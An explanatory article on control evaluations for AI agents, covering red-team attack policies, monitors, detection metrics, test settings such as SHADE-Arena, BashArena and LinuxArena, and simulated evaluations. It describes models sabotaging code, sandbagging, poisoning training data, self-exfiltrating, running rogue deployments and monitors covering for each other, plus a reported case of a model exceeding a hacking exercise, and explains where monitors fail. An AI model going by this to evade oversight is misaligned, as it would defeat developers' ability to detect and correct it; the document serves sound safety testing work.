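# Control evaluations for AI agents: testing safety measures before deployment

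## What a control evaluation tests

A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI agent would prevent or catch harm if the agent tried to cause it. Evaluators give a model a harmful goal, run it in a test environment with the safeguards on, and count how often the safeguards catch it. *Simulated Control Evaluations* (Olmo, Zhang and Tracy, 2026) calls this the standard way to measure whether such safeguards are good enough. AI developers now publish results from control evaluations alongside new models.

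An AI agent is a language model that can use tools such as a command line, a code repository, an email account or a web browser. A person gives it a job in ordinary words. The agent takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action until it judges the job done, sometimes working for hours without anyone watching each step. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent that makes a bad decision may have deleted files before anyone notices. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assessed the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that staff often gave the model tasks lasting an hour or a day, and that it had the opportunity to perform most of the harmful actions the company was worried about.

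The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines misalignment in *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?* as a difference between a model's objectives and those of its developers. This broad definition includes an agent that ignores an instruction simply because the instruction gets in the way of finishing the job. In the most serious case, which researchers call scheming, a model hides a plan to pursue its own aims.

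Developers train their models to behave well, but nobody can yet check that the training has worked in every situation. In 2026 AISI set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with a live internet connection and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards switched off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe leading models covertly changing code and helping users to commit fraud in high-stakes simulations. Simulations like these are a poor guide to how often models behave this way in ordinary work, but they show that safety training does not rule it out.

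A smaller trial at Anthropic is perhaps more informative. Researchers trained a model to put bugs into code only under particular conditions, then ran the company's alignment audit, which is meant to find bad tendencies. The audit missed this one, after succeeding in all three earlier exercises of the kind. The company's monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour. An audit can find only the behaviour it provokes, whereas a monitor runs while the agent does its actual work.

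A control measure is any safeguard outside the model. The most common is a monitor, usually a second AI model, which reads the agent's actions and sometimes its reasoning, and flags or blocks anything that looks harmful. Other measures include human approval for consequential actions, restricted access to sensitive systems, and a sandbox, a sealed-off computer for the agent to work in. None of these relies on the agent's good intentions. AISI describes this approach as conservative because developers assume that a model might be scheming and design the protections accordingly.

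### One test from start to finish

Suppose a company wants a coding agent to fix bugs in the software behind its customer accounts. (The company and its figures are invented, but the design is close to that of real tests.) The company already has a monitor that reads the full transcript of each job and gives it a suspicion score out of 100. If a job scores 80 or more, an engineer checks the code before it reaches customers. A control evaluation tests whether these measures would stop an agent that was working against the company.

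Two teams run the evaluation. The blue team designs and runs the safety measures, here the monitor and the engineer's check. The red team plays the adversary. It copies the software onto an isolated machine and chooses a legitimate main task, which here is to fix a site that logs customers out too soon. It then adds a harmful side task, which is to leave a flaw in the code that would let an outsider log in as any customer. The red team tells a model to do both and keep the side task secret. A model with these instructions is one example of an attack policy, the general name for whatever produces the harmful behaviour in a test. A red team can also train a model to carry out the attack, or write the attack as a script. The monitor receives the transcript, as it would in normal use, but no information about the side task.

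The model makes 100 attempts. After each one, a small program tries to log in through the flaw, so the teams know whether the side task succeeded regardless of the monitor's score. Suppose the flaw works in 40 runs and the agent fails to make it work in the other 60. The monitor flags 30 of the 40 and 45 of the 60. Its detection rate, the share of harmful attempts that it flags, is 75%. The stealth success rate, the share of all attempts in which the agent completes the side task without being flagged, is 10%.

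The share of attempts that go unflagged is easy to confuse with the stealth success rate. Of 100 attempts, 25 went unflagged, but the agent failed in 15 of those, so the stealth success rate was 10%. A more capable agent would fail less often, which could raise the stealth success rate even if the monitor stayed the same.

The teams also need to know how often the monitor flags honest work, because a monitor that flagged every job would catch every attack and be useless. So they run the agent on 200 ordinary jobs with no side task. The monitor flags four, a false positive rate of 2%. In practice, it has been hard to catch most side tasks without also flagging a lot of honest work. In Anthropic's *SHADE-Arena*, a set of 17 paired tasks from 2025, the best monitor caught 80% of side tasks only at a false positive rate above 20%, which Anthropic judged unworkable in real deployment. The pairs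 resemble the invented pair. In one of them, the agent reads a user's emails and repays money the user owes to friends, while secretly sending $5,000 to a stranger. SHADE-Arena's scoring is a little stricter than the company's, since an attack counts as a success only if the agent also finishes the main task.

A successful control evaluation shows that one red team, with the model and the time it had, could not get enough attacks past the safety measures. The strength of that evidence depends on how good the red team was. AISI says that a successful evaluation demonstrates that even adversarial models cannot cause unacceptable outcomes, which is too strong if taken literally.

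The method comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety and security nonprofit. Its researchers posted *AI Control* in December 2023. In that paper, a red team used GPT-4 to stand in for a model trying to hide flaws in its answers to programming problems. Bhatt, Rushing and colleagues later ran the first control evaluation in an agent environment, using 257 multi-step system administration tasks.

### How it differs from other safety tests

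Developers run several kinds of test before they release a model, and the results are easy to confuse. *AI Safety Atlas Chapter 5* (2025), from a textbook on AI safety, sorts the properties that evaluators measure into capability, propensity and control. Misuse red-teaming also belongs in the comparison, because on the surface it most resembles a control evaluation.

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something at all. For the coding agent, it tests whether the model can write a working login flaw with no monitor present. In the invented test, the model succeeded in 40 of 100 attempts.

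In a propensity evaluation, the evaluators give the model the ordinary repair job with no secret instruction and check whether it does something harmful anyway. For example, in September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's systems depend on.

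Misuse red-teaming tests whether a person with bad intentions can make the model cause harm. A tester poses as a criminal and tries to talk the model into writing the flaw. Developers took up this danger first. As late as October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's safety policy had so far applied mainly to high-stakes human misuse. The April 2026 update on Mythos Preview excludes intentional misuse and covers only harm that the model causes autonomously.

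Misuse red-teaming and control evaluations both involve telling a model to do harm. A refusal is the good result in misuse red-teaming, but it spoils a control evaluation run because a model that declines the harmful side task gives the monitor nothing to catch.

Control evaluations are closer to capability evaluations than the textbook division suggests. *Why it's hard to make settings for high-stakes control*, a post describing work at Redwood, states that control evaluations measure a model's capability to do bad things. That is fair, so long as "capability" means the ability to get past a particular set of safeguards. If the company buys a better monitor, the result of the control evaluation changes even though the model is just as skilled at writing login flaws. The result describes the agent and its safeguards together, so it is no longer valid once either changes.

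The tests also fail in different ways. *Red vs Blue, but for Evals* points out that a model could undermine a capability evaluation by doing badly on purpose, or a propensity evaluation by pretending to be aligned. Pretence is a growing concern because models can now often tell when they are being tested, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A control evaluation largely avoids this problem because the model is instructed to attack, so it matters little whether it recognises the test. But a model that deliberately attacks less effectively than it could can still make the safeguards look better than they are.

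### Attempt and success

Control evaluations rest on a simple piece of arithmetic. For a model to cause harm it has to attempt the harmful action, and the attempt has to succeed:

chance of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

Anthropic split its April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview in this way. One half estimated how likely the model was to attempt any of six routes to serious harm, such as undermining safety research. It drew on the alignment audit, records of the model's use inside the company, checks of the training data and experience with earlier models. The other half estimated how likely an attempt was to succeed despite the company's monitoring and security. Tests of the model's ability to act covertly informed both estimates, because a model that is good at hiding things can conceal a bad tendency from an audit or a bad action from a monitor.

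A control evaluation provides evidence about the chance that an attempt succeeds. It doesn't measure the chance that the agent makes an attempt, because the red team orders it to make one. So the 10% in the invented test does not mean that the agent has a one in ten chance of sabotaging the company. Suppose the agent does a million jobs a year and would attempt sabotage, unprompted, in one job out of every 100,000. At a stealth success rate of 10%, about one of its ten attempts a year would succeed. If the true rate of attempts is ten times higher, about ten would succeed. The company seldom knows that rate, but it can measure and improve its safeguards.

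The main argument for testing safeguards even when a model looks well behaved is that this impression could be wrong. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that Mythos Preview would not attempt any of the six routes. It had been more confident about earlier models, partly because they were less capable. If its judgement about Mythos Preview was wrong, the company would be relying on its monitoring and security alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still argues separately that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely and that catastrophic harm would probably be mitigated if some misalignment were present.

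Multiplying the number of attempts by their average success rate in a test can give the wrong answer, because the two are linked. An agent that chooses when to attack will do so where the safeguards are weak, so its attempts will succeed more often than the test average. Olmo and colleagues make this point about relying on averages. Anthropic also expects its blocking safeguards to reduce the number of attempts as well as their success, at least for a model with no settled harmful aim, which may give up a reckless shortcut when something stops it.

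### Why the attacker has to be manufactured

Before deployment, there are no real cases of agents doing harm on which to test a monitor. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) gives this as the reason developers test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts they produce for testing.

Data from deployment provides limited evidence of how well a monitor works, partly because serious misbehaviour is rare. Anthropic found Mythos Preview being dishonest about its rule-breaking, or trying to make it harder to notice, in fewer than two of every million completions. When the company tested one of its monitors, it had only seven real internal transcripts that showed reckless behaviour or a security risk. One version of the monitor flagged six of them and a later version flagged five. With so few cases, a single transcript changes the detection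 rate by 14 percentage points, so the test couldn't establish which version was better. Most of these incidents were also overt and came from a model pursuing its assigned task too aggressively, so they may not show how well a monitor would detect a model that meant harm and hid it.

Even with more incidents to study, a developer couldn't calculate a detection rate, because it would know only about the incidents somebody noticed. In a control evaluation, the red team orders every attack itself, so it knows how many there were and can calculate the share that were caught.

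The red team therefore uses a stand-in for any model that might be scheming. *Extending control evaluations to non-scheming threats* describes how this usually works. Models that might be scheming count as untrusted, and the red team replaces each with an adversarial substitute meant to approximate the worst it might do in deployment. Models the developer trusts, often including the monitor, stay as they are. Under the post's definition, a model is trusted if its behaviour in the test is representative of its behaviour in deployment in every respect that matters for safety. An untrusted model might behave perfectly whenever it suspects a test, so its good behaviour in a test doesn't show that it would be safe in deployment.

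An attacker created for an evaluation may not resemble a real one. AISI calls it a difficult, unsolved problem to show that synthetic attacks are representative of the harmful activity a monitor would encounter in deployment.

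## Stating the claim to be tested

Before a red team builds an attacker, the evaluators have to decide what result would disprove the developer's claim. Developers usually start with a worry, such as "the agent might sabotage our code", which is too vague to test.

Take the invented company again. Its coding agent now handles 10,000 tasks a week on the software behind its customer accounts, and its managers worry that the agent might leave a way in for an outsider. The head of engineering might reassure them like this:

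> Our monitoring is robust and would catch the agent if it tried to do anything seriously harmful.

No test could refute that. If the red team got an attack past the monitor, the company could always reply that the harm wasn't serious, or that "robust" never meant perfect. A claim that a test could refute is longer:

> The current version of our coding agent handles up to 10,000 tasks a week on the customer-accounts software. If it tried to leave a flaw that let an outsider log in as a customer, a working flaw would reach customers in at most 1% of attempts. The monitor reads the full transcript of every task, and an engineer checks every task it scores 80 or more before we release the code. The monitor flags at most 2% of honest tasks. We assume that the agent is hostile and that the monitor and the engineers are not. The attacker is the same model, with any instructions or extra training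 that our red team can devise in four weeks.

The company's earlier test, in which 10% of attempts succeeded without a flag, would refute this claim.

Each part of the claim prevents an excuse or a misunderstanding. If the company gave the agent access to its payroll system next month, the claim wouldn't cover that work. The harm is specific enough that a program can check for it by trying to log in. False positives are limited to 2% because that is 200 of the 10,000 weekly tasks, as many as the company's engineers have time to check. The description of the attacker matters a lot. AISI found that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the red team generated them.

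The 1% figure is a judgement that no test can supply. It depends on how much damage one success would do and how often the agent might plausibly try. The company wants a low figure because a single login flaw could expose every customer, whereas a company whose agent drafts advertisements could accept a much higher one. Either company should choose its figure before the test, because afterwards it would be tempted to choose one it had already met.

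### Six pathways to harm

In its April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic started from a very broad worry that a model with wide access inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, and so make serious harm more likely later. It then split the worry into six pathways, each an earlier step towards a catastrophe rather than the catastrophe itself. This makes testing easier, because a red team can check whether an agent plants a backdoor (a hidden way into a system) but can't stage the disaster that a later model might cause by using it.

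The right list of pathways depends on where the model works. Anthropic's February 2026 report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, listed eight, including sabotage inside other AI developers and inside major governments. In April the company left out pathways that depend on use outside the company, because only a small set of customers had access to Mythos Preview.

Anthropic rated the contribution of monitoring and related safeguards to its confidence that each pathway posed no major risk. A monitor with a high detection rate can still get a weak rating if detection alone wouldn't prevent the harm.

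| Pathway | What the model would do | Anthropic's rating of monitoring | What a monitor test could establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | Quietly do safety research badly, over and over | Weak | Very little, because each act looks like a mistake |
| Targeted undermining of safety research | Plant a few costly bugs or tamper with important experiments | Moderate | How often the monitor catches the bugs and the tampering |
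| Code backdoors | Leave security flaws for later models to use | Moderate | How often the monitor and code review catch a planted flaw |
| Poisoned training data | Slip in data that makes a later model misaligned | Weak | Whether the monitor catches the agent making the data, but not what the data does to the later model |
| Self-exfiltration | Copy a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, to an outside server and run it there | Weak | Whether the monitor notices an attempt, but not whether security stops it |
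| Persistent rogue deployment | Run a copy of itself inside the company without the usual safeguards | Weak | Whether the monitor notices the launch, but not what the copy does afterwards |

Code backdoors are best suited to testing a monitor, because the agent has to write the backdoor somewhere in its transcript and a program can check whether the backdoor works. Targeted undermining is almost as easy to test when it takes the form of code. Anthropic expects monitoring to be less effective when a model suggests hypotheses or interprets results, because bad advice doesn't leave broken code.

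A rogue deployment is harder to test because the agent would no longer be monitored. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* divides a rogue-deployment catastrophe into two steps. First, something goes wrong while the safety measures are running. Then the rogue deployment causes the catastrophe. A detection rate from a control evaluation applies only to the first step, because the monitor can't detect anything a copy does once it is running unmonitored.

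Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. Diffuse sandbagging, which consists of many small failures such as a buggy script or an experiment that takes too long, is the hard case because an honest model produces such failures too. A program can establish that the attack in the login test worked, but not that a model wrote a clumsy script on purpose. The model's reasoning may not help either. Anthropic points out that low-level sandbagging is so simple that a model probably doesn't need to reason about it in words. The problem may get worse, since the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

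Anthropic relied mainly on its staff here, who reviewed the model's work in every critical part of its research. It therefore thought sandbagging was unlikely to lead staff to a fundamentally wrong conclusion on a project that was somebody's main priority, or to make a specific experiment on such a project take more than four times as long. It also argued that staff would notice any sandbagging severe enough to matter. That argument is weaker than it looks, because researchers notice bad work when they know how good it should have been, and with a new model nobody is quite sure. They can compare the work with what the model does on other subjects, but that helps only if the model does its best on those. Anthropic expects human review to offer less protection as models become more reliable and people depend on them more.

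A developer can still test a claim about sandbagging if the claim is about the finished work. The red team could tell a model to do research projects subtly badly, have staff review them in the usual way, and count how often the staff reached the wrong answer. This would test the reviewers more than the monitor.

### Reversible and irreversible harm

A company needs a different kind of claim for failures it can fix before they do damage than for failures it can't. A login flaw does no damage until somebody uses it, so if an engineer finds it first, the company can remove the code and lose very little. But if an agent sends customer records to an outsider, the company can't get them back.

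When harm is reversible, finding out afterwards can be enough. Anthropic's main monitoring is asynchronous, meaning it reads transcripts after the agent has acted. The claim to test is that staff would catch at least one attempt soon enough to undo the damage and search for others. This doesn't require a high detection rate if the agent keeps trying. A monitor that catches 30% of attempts has about a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts, if each detection is independent of the others. Anthropic reasons this way about targeted undermining and code backdoors.

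The reasoning fails if the agent attacks only once. Anthropic thinks that Mythos Preview would probably attack several times if it attacked at all, and supports this with a calculation. Suppose that a model has *n* good opportunities and decides independently at each one whether to attack. The chance of exactly one attack is highest when the model attacks with probability 1/*n* each time, and it is then

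(1 − 1/*n*)^(*n* − 1)

As *n* grows, this falls towards 37%. So even at that rate, the model would attack either never or at least twice about 63% of the time. That 63% is correct, but it includes the cases in which the model never attacks. Among the cases with at least one attack, about 58% have exactly one. The calculation therefore doesn't show that a model which attacks once will probably attack again. A model more inclined to attack would usually do so more than once, but a control evaluation can't measure that inclination.

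When harm is irreversible, every attempt counts, and something has to stop the action before it takes effect. AISI used simulated deployments to compare reviewing actions before they run with reviewing them afterward. Holding every action for review was much more expensive but consistently safer. A weaker monitor that reviewed actions before they ran did better than the best monitor that reviewed them afterward, so in this case timing mattered more than the quality of the monitor.

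There is less evidence about blocking than about monitoring. For its most autonomous internal agents, Anthropic used either sandboxes or classifiers that block suspicious actions. In April it had tested neither measure against the six pathways, and thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of the two measures. It also had protections further from the agent, including security around the model's weights. By August Anthropic was making separate claims about irreversible threats, diffuse sandbagging and other reversible threats.

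The invented company's claim requires blocking, because the engineer checks flagged code before release. If the agent could also read customer records, the company would need a second claim, that its sandbox would stop the records from leaving. One leak could ruin the company, so the acceptable failure rate would have to be well below 1%.

### Apollo Research's six claims about monitoring

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming, wants outside evaluators to work inside AI developers. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that these evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, November 2026) applies the idea to the monitoring of agents that developers use internally, and proposes six claims, beginning with coverage, capability and trust.

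The coverage claim is that monitors run everywhere the developer deploys agents internally. To check this, evaluators would need an inventory of everywhere agents run, to compare with the monitor's logs and the developer's computing records. A red team is little use here. Few developers could make the claim without exceptions. In April, Anthropic's main monitoring pipeline covered most agent use but only a minority of agents' work in sandboxes. Separate monitors covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Gaps in coverage reduce the share of all attacks that monitors catch. A monitor that reads 80% of the work and catches 90% of the attacks it reads will catch 72% of all attacks, if attacks are spread evenly across the work.

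The capability claim is that the monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment if one occurred. Control evaluations are most useful for testing this claim, though other evidence helps. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming. Auditing ordinary traffic is a useful addition to simulated attacks because it may reveal something real that the monitor missed. Like the head of engineering's reassurance, the capability claim as stated specifies neither an attacker nor an acceptable failure rate, and evaluators would have to add both before they could test it.

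The trust claim is that "the monitors are trusted". To support it, the evidence would have to show that a monitor's reports are as faithful to its inputs in deployment as in a test.

monika_j and Hobbhahn are also concerned with what happens after detection: whether anyone would notice an agent subverting a monitor, and whether the developer would disclose the incident appropriately. Evaluators could test this with a drill, by planting a harmful transcript in ordinary traffic and following it until somebody acts. Anthropic ran a small test of one link in this chain. It put five transcripts from a red-team exercise into a day's traffic, and the stage that filters flags before a researcher sees them passed on four. It had not evaluated how well the investigations that followed a detection would work.

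Apollo Research's wider case for continuing to develop frontier AI also depends on monitoring. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that developers must be able to make with confidence, including that the model never attempted subversion during internal deployment. A developer with poor coverage or a weak monitor couldn't know that. But the six monitoring claims leave out sandboxes and blocking, as monika_j and Hobbhahn make clear, so a developer could support all six and still be unable to show that it would prevent an irreversible harm.

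### Which models to trust

Because the red team replaces only the untrusted models, a developer has to choose carefully which models to trust. The best candidate is usually an older or weaker model, because it is less likely to be able to fake good behaviour throughout serious testing, but it may also be a weaker monitor. According to monika_j and Hobbhahn, developers often build their monitors from their own internal models. Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview with its immediate predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6.

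Anthropic checked whether its models were covering for one another. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from important settings where Claude models had acted as monitors or graders. They found few important misses and no signs of deliberate tampering. They also staged situations in which a misaligned monitor might want to overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself, and saw nothing concerning. Anthropic describes this exercise as small and probably not very realistic. Opus 4.6 also did much of the grading, which is a problem in a test of whether Claude models judge one another honestly.

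If a developer trusts a hostile monitor, it learns almost nothing from its control evaluation about the attacks that matter most. The monitor could catch 95% of attacks in the test and then ignore a real one. More tests of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in the 95% figure.

A monitor can also be unreliable without being hostile. Suppose it overlooks one transcript in 100. If these lapses are random, the company misses about 1% more of the attacks, and it will soon learn from the other 99% that something is wrong with the agent. But if the same unusual input makes the agent attack and makes the monitor overlook the attack, the company could miss every attack of that kind. Such shared failures are probably more likely when the agent and the monitor are similar models.

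A developer that can't justify trusting its monitor should list it among the hostile models and have the red team replace it as well. The claim is then much harder to support, because any protection has to come from people and ordinary security. The invented company can avoid this only if it has good evidence that its monitor can be trusted. It shouldn't trust the monitor just because doing so makes the test easier to run.

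### Threats other than scheming

Control evaluations began as a way to deal with scheming models, but a model can do the same damage for other reasons. Someone may have poisoned its training data, or a user may have jailbroken it with an input designed to override its safety training. It may also misbehave so rarely that it passes every test and then does harm somewhere in millions of real tasks. One proposal is to redefine a control evaluation as a way to put an upper limit on the harm from a model's worst behaviour in deployment, whatever the cause. Evaluators would list the plausible kinds of untrusted model when they state the claim, then rule out or test each one.

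The cause affects how skilled the attacker is. A model with poisoned training data may have learned a plan from whoever poisoned it, so it could be more dangerous than a schemer that has to work everything out for itself. Anthropic accepts that its safeguards would be somewhat less effective in this case, because they rely significantly on the model not knowing how they work, but it thinks such poisoning is very unlikely.

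Red teams have mostly avoided these distinctions by making the attacker as strong as they can. If they may use any prompt and any training, their substitute represents a model that is scheming, poisoned and jailbroken at once. This is a sensible way to start, since one severe test covers several threats. But a system may fail this test even though it would be safe against any attacker it is likely to meet. The developer can then consider the threats separately and estimate the danger from each more precisely.

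Testing against even a very strong covert attacker doesn't cover the mistakes of a careless agent. Anthropic's threat model includes harm that a model causes as a side effect, and the company thought that if Mythos Preview put a vulnerability into code, it would most likely do so to get around a technical obstacle. Anthropic's monitoring was less well suited to accidents. The model twice accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the pipeline brought neither to a researcher's attention, probably because its later stage concentrated on the high-risk pathways. The invented company's claim has a similar gap, because it covers only flaws that the agent leaves deliberately. To close it, the red team could copy real mistakes from the company's old code into some of the test tasks and count how many reach customers.

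## Building the test setting

The fictional company can't test its claim on the live customer-accounts software, because a successful attack would expose real customers. It needs what researchers call a control setting, an environment where an agent can do ordinary work and carry out damaging attacks without hurting anyone.

### The parts of a setting

The company's first test already had most of the parts: an environment (the copied software), a main task, a side task, a program that checks for the flaw, and honest runs for comparison. In a fuller setting, the copied software should be filled with made-up customers. The agent should have the same tools and permissions as in its normal job, since with fewer it would have fewer ways to attack. The main tasks can come from the company's list of old bugs, and the honest runs should use the same main tasks as the attack runs. Otherwise the monitor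 might only be telling the tasks apart, rather than telling attacks from honest work.

Redwood Research's *BashArena and Control Setting Design*, a post about a setting it built, explains why the main tasks have to be hard. If an older model that the company trusts could fix the bugs just as well, the company should use that model instead. The main tasks should also require whatever access the side tasks require. If the bug fixes never touched the login code, the company could lock the agent out of that code without losing anything, so the test would be about a problem the company had already solved.

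A good side task is also something an honest agent would almost never do by accident. Redwood Research ran honest agents in BashArena to confirm that they didn't set off its side-task checks. The company's side task is worse here, because honest programmers and agents do leave login flaws by mistake. The company should run its login program on the honest runs too. If three of the 200 honest runs contain a working flaw, then one or two of the red team's 40 successes may be ordinary bugs.

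### SHADE-Arena, BashArena and LinuxArena

Three settings recur in published work, and two of them, BashArena and LinuxArena, come from Redwood. The LinuxArena figures in the table are for the sample that Olmo and colleagues used in their October 2026 study.

| Setting | Legitimate work | Harmful side tasks | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | Assistant work, such as handling a user's email and payments | Matched to each main task, such as sending money to a stranger | 17 pairs |
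| BashArena | System administration, data processing, low-level programming and security work | Run malware, send out secrets, give a user unauthorised privileges, disable the firewall | 637 main tasks and four side tasks |
| LinuxArena | Engineering on software applications, such as a copy of the chat service Slack | Many harms to the application, such as destroying its data | 1,000 pairs, with 92 side tasks in ten environments |

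In SHADE-Arena, the monitor reads the agent's actions and their results and gives the transcript a suspicion score. The agent can think in a private scratchpad that the monitor doesn't see. To succeed, an attack has to complete both the main task and the side task and keep its suspicion score below the threshold. Every side task belongs to one main task, which makes the pairs coherent, but with only 17 pairs, one odd pair could noticeably change the result.

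BashArena has far more main tasks because a language model wrote them. These tasks take about 50 rounds of tool use on average. Redwood wrote the four side tasks by hand because it found that models couldn't yet design reliable ones. Programs score both kinds of task, and neither team sees the scoring code.

For LinuxArena, Olmo and colleagues used five monitors. Each read the whole transcript and scored its suspicion from 0 to 10, three times over, and the researchers took the average. A program then determined whether the side task had succeeded. They combined the two results into a measure called safety:

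safety = share detected ÷ (share detected + share that succeed undetected)

In the company's first test, the monitor detected 75 of 100 attempts and ten succeeded undetected, so safety was 75 ÷ 85, or about 88%. The calculation excludes the 15 attempts that failed undetected. A stealth success rate of 10% and a safety of 88% describe the same test, so a reader comparing two settings has to check which measure each one uses.

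Settings also differ in how much the defenders know. Redwood Research tells the blue team as much as it can about the side tasks. It argues that otherwise nobody could tell whether a monitor did well by recognising malicious behaviour or by guessing what the evaluators counted as an attack. In deployment there is no given list of side tasks, but a company can write down the harms it fears most. It seems fair to give the monitor that list without revealing which harm, if any, the agent is attempting in a particular run.

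### Executing attacks or simulating them

In all three settings, the agent's actions have real effects inside the environment, so a program can check whether an attack worked. But companies will deploy their agents in settings with different software, tasks, and opportunities for harm. A monitor that catches most attacks on BashArena's servers might do much worse on a bank's payment system.

The obvious test setting is a copy of the deployment, which the invented company can make because its software is fairly self-contained. A working copy may be too expensive or impossible to make for an agent that relies on dozens of internal services and on outside systems that change hourly.

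Olmo and colleagues, who work at Redwood, propose having a language model play the part of the environment. They call this a simulated control evaluation. Most companies already have what it needs, which is transcripts of agents doing honest work and a snapshot of the code. The test runs as follows:

1. The evaluators take a real job from the records and add a harmful side task.
2. The attacking model chooses an action, such as reading a file or running a command.
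3. A second model, the simulator, writes what the computer would have returned. It can consult the honest transcript of the same job and search the code. No command actually runs.
4. The attacking model reads this reply and chooses its next action, and so on until it finishes.
5. The monitor scores the transcript as usual. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and the scoring rules and estimates the chance that the side task would have succeeded.

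To test whether this works, the researchers needed a deployment where they could also execute the attacks, so they used LinuxArena as a stand-in. For each of the 1,000 task pairs, they collected two simulated attacks, two executed attacks and one honest run. They also executed 1,000 attacks in BashArena with the same attacking model and monitors. They could then compare how well simulated attacks on LinuxArena's own tasks and executed attacks in BashArena predicted the LinuxArena results.

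Simulation predicted safety much more accurately than BashArena. With each monitor set to flag 5% of honest runs, its typical error was 3.6 percentage points, against 10.1 for BashArena (measured as root mean squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily). For the monitors' suspicion scores, the error was about 0.26 points on the ten-point scale for simulation and 2.8 for BashArena. Simulation was more accurate than the whole BashArena evaluation even with fewer than 50 attacks, a sample less than 5% as large as the set of LinuxArena tasks it was predicting.

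BashArena may be an easy baseline to beat, since it has only four side tasks, but a second comparison doesn't depend on it. Safety in LinuxArena varied across categories of side task, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. Predicting each category's safety from the exact LinuxArena average would typically be off by that much, whereas the simulation's systematic error was 4.6 points. This is perhaps the study's most useful result, because an agent that chooses when to attack will look for the weak categories.

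The judge put the success rate of simulated attacks at 25.4%, close to the true rate of 25.5% for executed attacks. This match is less impressive than it looks, because the judge overestimated success by 3.7 points when it read transcripts of executed attacks. If it overestimated the simulated attacks by the same amount, they actually succeeded less often than the executed ones, and the overestimate happened to offset the difference.

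The simulated attacks also helped improve a monitor. The researchers gave a small monitor descriptions of attacks from the simulation and tested it on executed attacks it hadn't seen. These descriptions improved the monitor more than descriptions from BashArena did, and nearly as much as descriptions of attacks executed in the same environment.

When the environment is simulated, evaluators can't be certain whether an attack worked. The simulator can read the code, but it often lacks information about what is in a database or how another service would respond, so it makes up something plausible. When the researchers had the simulator criticise and revise its own work, its transcripts became harder to tell from real ones, but its predictions became less accurate, apparently because it had started inventing believable network problems.

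The test setting also needs a simulator that the developer can trust. A hostile one could help conceal successful attacks, making the safeguards look better than they are. Olmo and colleagues don't yet know how to get reliable results from a simulator they can't trust. A red team that spends weeks improving its attacks against the simulator may also end up with attacks that work only there.

The biggest doubt is whether the simulator's accuracy carries over to real companies. LinuxArena was built for testing, and the simulator could read its code. Companies need simulation most when their agents depend on systems nobody can copy, but those are the systems a simulator has the least information about. The researchers also tried the simulator on records of ordinary agent sessions at Redwood, and its output resembled the real sessions more closely than LinuxArena did. Those sessions contained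 no attacks, so the researchers couldn't use them to test the simulator's predictions of attack success or safety.

A sensible company would use both methods. It could simulate attacks across all of its agent's work, then execute a sample of them in whatever part of the system it can copy. If the simulated and executed results differed greatly on the sample, the company would know not to rely on the simulation for the rest.

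### Flaws that make a setting mislead

Redwood Research calls a strategy "overpowered" if it works much better in the test setting than it would in reality. Either team can find such strategies, and both have a strong incentive to look for them. Redwood spent a substantial part of the work on BashArena finding and removing them.

An early version of the firewall task gave the blue team such an advantage. It checked for a list of specific ways to disable a firewall, so the blue team could just watch for those. The revised version tested whether traffic got through. Evaluators can spot this kind of flaw by comparing the monitor with a few crude rules. If the rules do just as well, the side task is too easy to recognise. It is also a bad sign if detection drops sharply when the red team switches to a new side task of similar difficulty.

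Sometimes the defenders don't need to spot the side task because they can block it with almost no loss of performance on the main tasks. Cutting off BashArena's internet access made three of its four side tasks impossible, while the agent's score on the main tasks fell only from 59% to 55%. If a real deployment lost so little, its managers should cut off internet access immediately. But Redwood attributed the small drop largely to its own scoring, because most of the main tasks involved the internet but only a fraction of the checks tested the parts that needed it.

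A main task in BashArena has 12 checks on average, and some are impossible to pass except by guessing, because the written description leaves out something the check requires. If an agent had to pass every check, one bad check would make the whole task impossible. Redwood therefore gave partial credit, but this meant an agent could skip the dangerous parts of a task and lose little credit.

A broken check can make the safeguards look better than they are, by missing a working login flaw, or worse, by counting a flaw nobody could use. Impossible main tasks are a particular danger under SHADE-Arena's rules, because every attack on them counts as a failure, which also makes the safeguards look better. An engineer can find most of these faults by reading a few dozen transcripts and comparing them with the scores. Main tasks that the agent never completes, even in honest runs, are worth checking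 early.

Another flaw, harder to see in the overall figures, is that the success rate can depend mostly on a few tasks. Suppose the company's 100 attempts consist of five attempts on each of 20 bugs, and the agent produces 40 working login flaws, a success rate of 40%. If it succeeds every time on six bugs with messy login code, but in only ten of the 70 attempts on the others, the 40% depends mostly on how many messy bugs the red team happened to choose. With two of them instead of six, and the same success rates on each kind of bug, the overall rate would have been about 23%. A table of successes by task shows the problem. Olmo and colleagues found a similar pattern in their prediction errors, with five of the 92 side tasks accounting for about half of the total squared error.

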